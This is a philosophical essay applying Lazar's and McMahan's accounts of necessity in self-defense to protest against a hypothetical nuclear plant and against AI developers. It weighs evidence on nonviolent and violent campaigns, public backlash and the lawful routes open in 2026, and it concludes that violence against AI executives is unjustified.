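A man has two ways to stop an attacker who is trying to kill him. Shooting her dead has a 90% chance of saving him, while disarming her, which would break one of her ribs, has a 50% chance. Lazar (2012) uses this case in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* to show that the usual idea of necessity is too simple. If the man had to choose the least harmful means that might work, he would have to disarm her even if this gave him only a 10% chance of surviving. If he could choose whichever proportionate means was most likely to work, he could kill her even if disarming her had an 85% chance of saving him.

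Lazar therefore compares options in pairs. A more harmful option is necessary only if its extra protection justifies the extra harm it risks. In a simplified example, one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second protects the victims better but fails the test, because it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. Harm to an attacker counts for less in these comparisons than harm to a bystander.

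Lazar judges the options by what a reasonable person would believe given the defender's evidence. A man who shoots his attacker can meet the condition even if pressing a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them, provided he could not have known about the button. This standard helps the residents, who cannot know in advance whether a protest will work, but they may not rely on an estimate that a reasonable person with the same evidence would reject. Lazar leaves open exactly what reasonableness requires, so the residents and the operator would probably argue about that as well as about the chance of an accident.

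A defender may also have to accept a lower chance of success to spare bystanders. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines ten culpable people who are about to kill 100 innocent ones. A rescuer could kill all ten, with a 99% chance of saving all 100. Or she could kill only one and be certain of saving all 100, but this would also kill two bystanders. McMahan thinks she must choose the first option, although it kills more people and is less likely to work. But he also thinks the intended victim of a murder should give a bystander a painful bruise rather than kill the murderer.

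Suppose activists in version B could close the plant permanently by seizing its control room, but a struggle there had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the accident. That risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, as many as ten years of normal operation. The seizure would make the residents safer only if the plant would otherwise have run for more than ten years.

### A blockade that adds two points

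Suppose that a lawful campaign in version A has a 10% chance of closing the plant, and that a short blockade of its gates would raise that chance to 12% by drawing attention to the danger. Closing the plant would prevent 100 deaths a year, so the blockade would save two lives a year on average, which could justify a good deal of inconvenience.

But the blockade might anger people who would otherwise have backed the campaign. If the campaign loses 3 points of public support, and each lost point lowers the chance of closure by one percentage point, the overall chance of closure falls to 9%. The residents would be worse off than if they had never blocked the gates.

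| Plan | Chance of closing the plant | Average deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful campaign | 10% | 10 |
| Campaign and blockade, no backlash | 12% | 12 |
| Campaign and blockade, with backlash | 9% | 9 |
| Campaign and a second lawsuit | 12% | 12 |

If a second lawsuit would help as much as the blockade without hurting anybody, the blockade is unnecessary even if it causes no backlash. The residents could answer that they have the time and money for both, but they would have to show that the blockade would achieve something beyond what the lawsuit would.

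The residents will seldom know whether a backlash is coming. If they think it as likely as not, the blockade still adds half a point on average, but if the chance is above two-thirds, it does more harm than good. So they need some idea of how people usually respond to disruptive protest, and of whether more forceful campaigns get better results.

### Violent and non-violent campaigns since 1900

The best-known evidence concerns campaigns against governments. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. They found that 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. In their book of the same title, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants. More people are willing to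 join a campaign if they don't have to fight, and a large and varied campaign can more easily win over the soldiers, officials and business leaders on whom the government depends.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, updated the figures to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of the non-violent and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded, meaning that they achieved their aim within a year of their peak. Both methods have become less effective, and since 2010 fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to smaller movements. In the 1990s, the average non-violent campaign involved 2.7% of a country's population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010.

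These percentages do not show that non-violence caused the successes, because people may take up arms where their prospects are already poor. A statistical model has to allow for such differences. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the eight models in the 2011 book. Non-violence had a statistically significant effect in some of them, but not in the one that allowed for the most other factors. The book had marked that result as significant because non-violence and the number of participants were significant together.

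Dworschak also suspects that the data leave out many non-violent failures, because a peaceful campaign that fails may never reach the foreign press, while an armed rebellion attracts attention even if it loses. Fabrice Lehoucq had listed 13 missing campaigns in South America, of which 11 were non-violent, and only three of those 11 had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed non-violent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main statistical finding. One more failure would hardly change the success rate of 53%, so the simulations show that the models are sensitive to small changes in the data, but they give no reason to think that violence works better.

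Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluded that the book misreported some results and that the data provide no clear basis for a large non-violent advantage. They added that this is not evidence that non-violence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists a working paper from August in which the two call the evidence "surprisingly strong".

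The residents do not need to settle this argument, because on Lazar's account anyone who proposes the more harmful method has to show that it offers enough extra protection to justify the harm. A violent campaign would fail that test even if it were as effective as a non-violent one, and the critics do not claim that violent campaigns are more effective.

### How the public responds to disruption

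A blockade is usually non-violent, so the comparison with armed rebellion doesn't help much in judging it. Experiments on public opinion are more useful. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people learned about protests of varying extremity by several movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, mainly because they identified with the protesters less. In five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to the cause itself.

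Disruption by one group may nevertheless help another. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people. When a movement included a group with radical tactics, participants saw its moderate group as less radical by comparison and supported it more. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. People were not randomly assigned to hear about the protests, so the study could not rule out other causes.

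Violence by protesters seems more likely to damage their cause. Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5% in presidential elections. He also compared places where rain had kept people indoors with places where it had not, and estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%.

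A loss of 3 points of support, as in the example of the plant, is therefore quite plausible, but so is a gain for a lawful group that keeps its distance from the blockade. The experiments recorded what people thought soon after learning about a protest. They did not follow participants to the next election or test whether protest affects a decision to close a plant.

### From governments to companies

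Evidence about resistance to dictators may not apply to resistance to a power company or an AI developer. Chenoweth and Olsen (2016), in *Can Civil Resistance Work Against Corporations?*, examined 185 campaigns against companies in Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico and Indonesia, using news reports, company records and accounts by activists and human rights groups. Campaigners won a material concession or everything they asked for in 21% of the 97 campaigns with a single event and 49% of the 88 with two or more.

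Persistence may have produced some of this difference. But protesters are more likely to come back when a company shows signs of giving way, which would produce the same pattern even if further events achieved nothing. The study covered only civil resistance, so it provides no evidence about how violent campaigns against companies fare. Many of the concessions fell well short of closing a business.

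Companies were more likely to concede if they were large or changing their leaders, and less likely if the state depended heavily on their industry. Large AI developers meet the size condition, but governments increasingly want their products, which counts against the campaigners. These four countries also differ from the United States in wealth and in how their courts work.

An AI company needs engineers, investors and customers, just as a ruler needs soldiers and officials, and any of them can withdraw their support. A campaign that removes a dictator has usually achieved its aim. But if one AI company closed, its staff could join its rivals and carry on, so people who want the whole industry to slow down need a rule that binds every company. A campaign for such a rule has to win over legislators, which makes it more like an ordinary political campaign than a revolution.

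The campaign for a pause in AI development would also have to grow. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses on 20 October, when activists called for a pause and for Congress to regulate the industry. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Recent non-violent campaigns against governments have involved an average of 1.3% of the population at their peak, which in the United States would be more than four million people. The organiser, Irreplaceable, had existed only since August, and its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions, who know how to build a larger movement.

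### The lawful routes open in December 2026

Whether a defensive act is necessary depends on the alternatives, so it matters what people worried about AI can still do within the law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. None has become law, and one is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and one of the three would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

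Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Writing to a new member of Congress this winter is therefore more useful than petitioning would have been for the protesters in *Schoon*, whom the court told to petition a Congress that had already voted against them.

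States are also using the courts. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, following Florida, in cases that mostly concern harm to users, especially children. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relates more closely to the fear of losing control of AI, and a judge could order the changes it seeks without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

None of these routes is sure to work. A president can veto a bill, and companies can settle a lawsuit or delay it for years. But a lawful campaign can use several routes at once without injuring anyone, and an alternative that injures people would have to achieve considerably more to be justified.

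### Why force against people fails

Sam Altman's home was attacked twice in April 2026, after a reported threat against OpenAI's staff in November 2025. Fortune reports that it was unclear whether the second attackers were targeting him. Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the first attack, and *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) called it "utterly indefensible".

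Such violence would be wrong even if AI companies were wrongfully endangering everyone. On McMahan's view, a person is liable to be harmed only if harming them would prevent or put right another harm. If an AI company lost its chief executive, its board would appoint another, and its models and competitors would still exist. An attack on the executive would therefore prevent nothing, so he could not be liable to it, however much he was to blame. Someone who attacked him anyway would be punishing him, which no private person has the authority to do.

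A defender has to prevent something, and she fails to if a rival or a successor will carry on regardless. This does not vindicate the companies' argument that somebody else would build the technology anyway, because a developer is still responsible for what it does.

An attack on one person meant to frighten others out of the field would use that person's injury to coerce thousands, most of whom are liable to very little. It would probably also drive away the wrong people. Staff who already doubt what their company is doing have the most reason to leave, and they include many of those who work on making its models safer.

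The estimates of danger are also disputed. Informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from well under 1% to more than 50%, so an act that seems proportionate to someone with a high estimate seems grossly disproportionate to someone with a low one. Lazar's reasonable defender would have to treat this disagreement as evidence that she might be wrong.

Attacks also endanger people who have nothing to do with AI, such as an executive's children, neighbours and cleaners. McMahan's rescuer had to accept a lower chance of saving 100 people because the more reliable method would have killed two bystanders. An attacker who has no realistic chance of saving anyone cannot justify exposing bystanders to even a small risk.

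A backlash is likely too. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes the questions that campaign groups faced after the first attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledged that the suspect had posted 34 messages in the group's public online forum over about two years, though he had no role in the organisation. Some commentators used the attack to present the whole movement as dangerous. Companies may also respond to violence by becoming more secretive, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn what they are building.

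Even an effective attack over AI would be unjust to people who are not liable to it, and most people who work for AI companies have done far too little to become liable to serious injury. The case against violence therefore does not depend on necessity alone. If violence were wrong only because it doesn't work, a more effective attack might seem acceptable. In another paper, Lazar examines a similar claim about war, that attacks on non-combatants are wrong only because they are never necessary.

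After the attack, OpenAI rejected violence in a statement quoted by KRDO and said that getting AI right means working "through the democratic process". Campaigners can hold the company to that statement when it lobbies against a bill.

### If the law is too slow

The strongest reply is that lawful routes may take longer than people have. Most of the measures in one of the three federal proposals would start only 18 months after it became law. If it passed in the summer of 2027, they would take effect around the beginning of 2029, which could be after the disaster if Wynd Kaufmyn's forecast of one to three years is right.

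This reply does change what necessity permits. Suppose time is so short that the lawful campaign against the plant has only a 1% chance of success. A blockade that adds 2 percentage points would triple the residents' chances, and a backlash could reduce them by at most 1 point. People who honestly and reasonably believe that the law is too slow therefore have a better case for peaceful disruption, including strikes, mass resignations and sit-ins. They also have a stronger reason to publish evidence of danger that a company is hiding, and to ask a court for an emergency order. But a blockade that works only by persuading legislators cannot succeed before the legislature acts.

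The same reply does not justify violence against people. An attack that would not prevent a catastrophe is no more effective because Congress is slow. Nor does it become necessary when every other plan has failed, because an act is necessary only if it protects somebody. McMahan allows that a person could reach the point where nothing permissible would save her. Her position would be terrible, but it would not give her a right to injure people when injuring them would not save her either.

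Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win* (2026) reports a study led by Ilker Kalin, which found that non-violent movements tend to succeed sooner than violent ones as well as more often. This comparison has the same problem as Chenoweth and Stephan's, since movements that turn to violence may have had harder tasks to begin with. The finding still counts against the assumption that violence works faster.

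Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, expect rapid automation to put so many people out of work that labour movements around the world could force governments to ban advanced AI research. They consider the objection that this would come too late, because models may become dangerous before businesses adopt them widely. They reply that investors will stop paying for larger models unless companies sell products along the way, so mass job losses should come before the most dangerous systems. This is less reassuring when a company uses its strongest model, before selling it, to develop the next one, as Anthropic was doing with Model 2.

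Their paper also shows how hard it is to justify harming people for a distant benefit, even without violence. Some philosophers have suggested letting AI accidents happen so that the public will demand a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious accidents to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They admit that their own plan, which might mean opposing policies that slow automation, faces a similar objection and is "at the very least, ethically dubious". The workers who would lose their jobs are not liable to that harm, so the plan would have to meet the wide proportionality condition. Campaigners could avoid the problem by helping workers to organise now and supporting measures to protect them.
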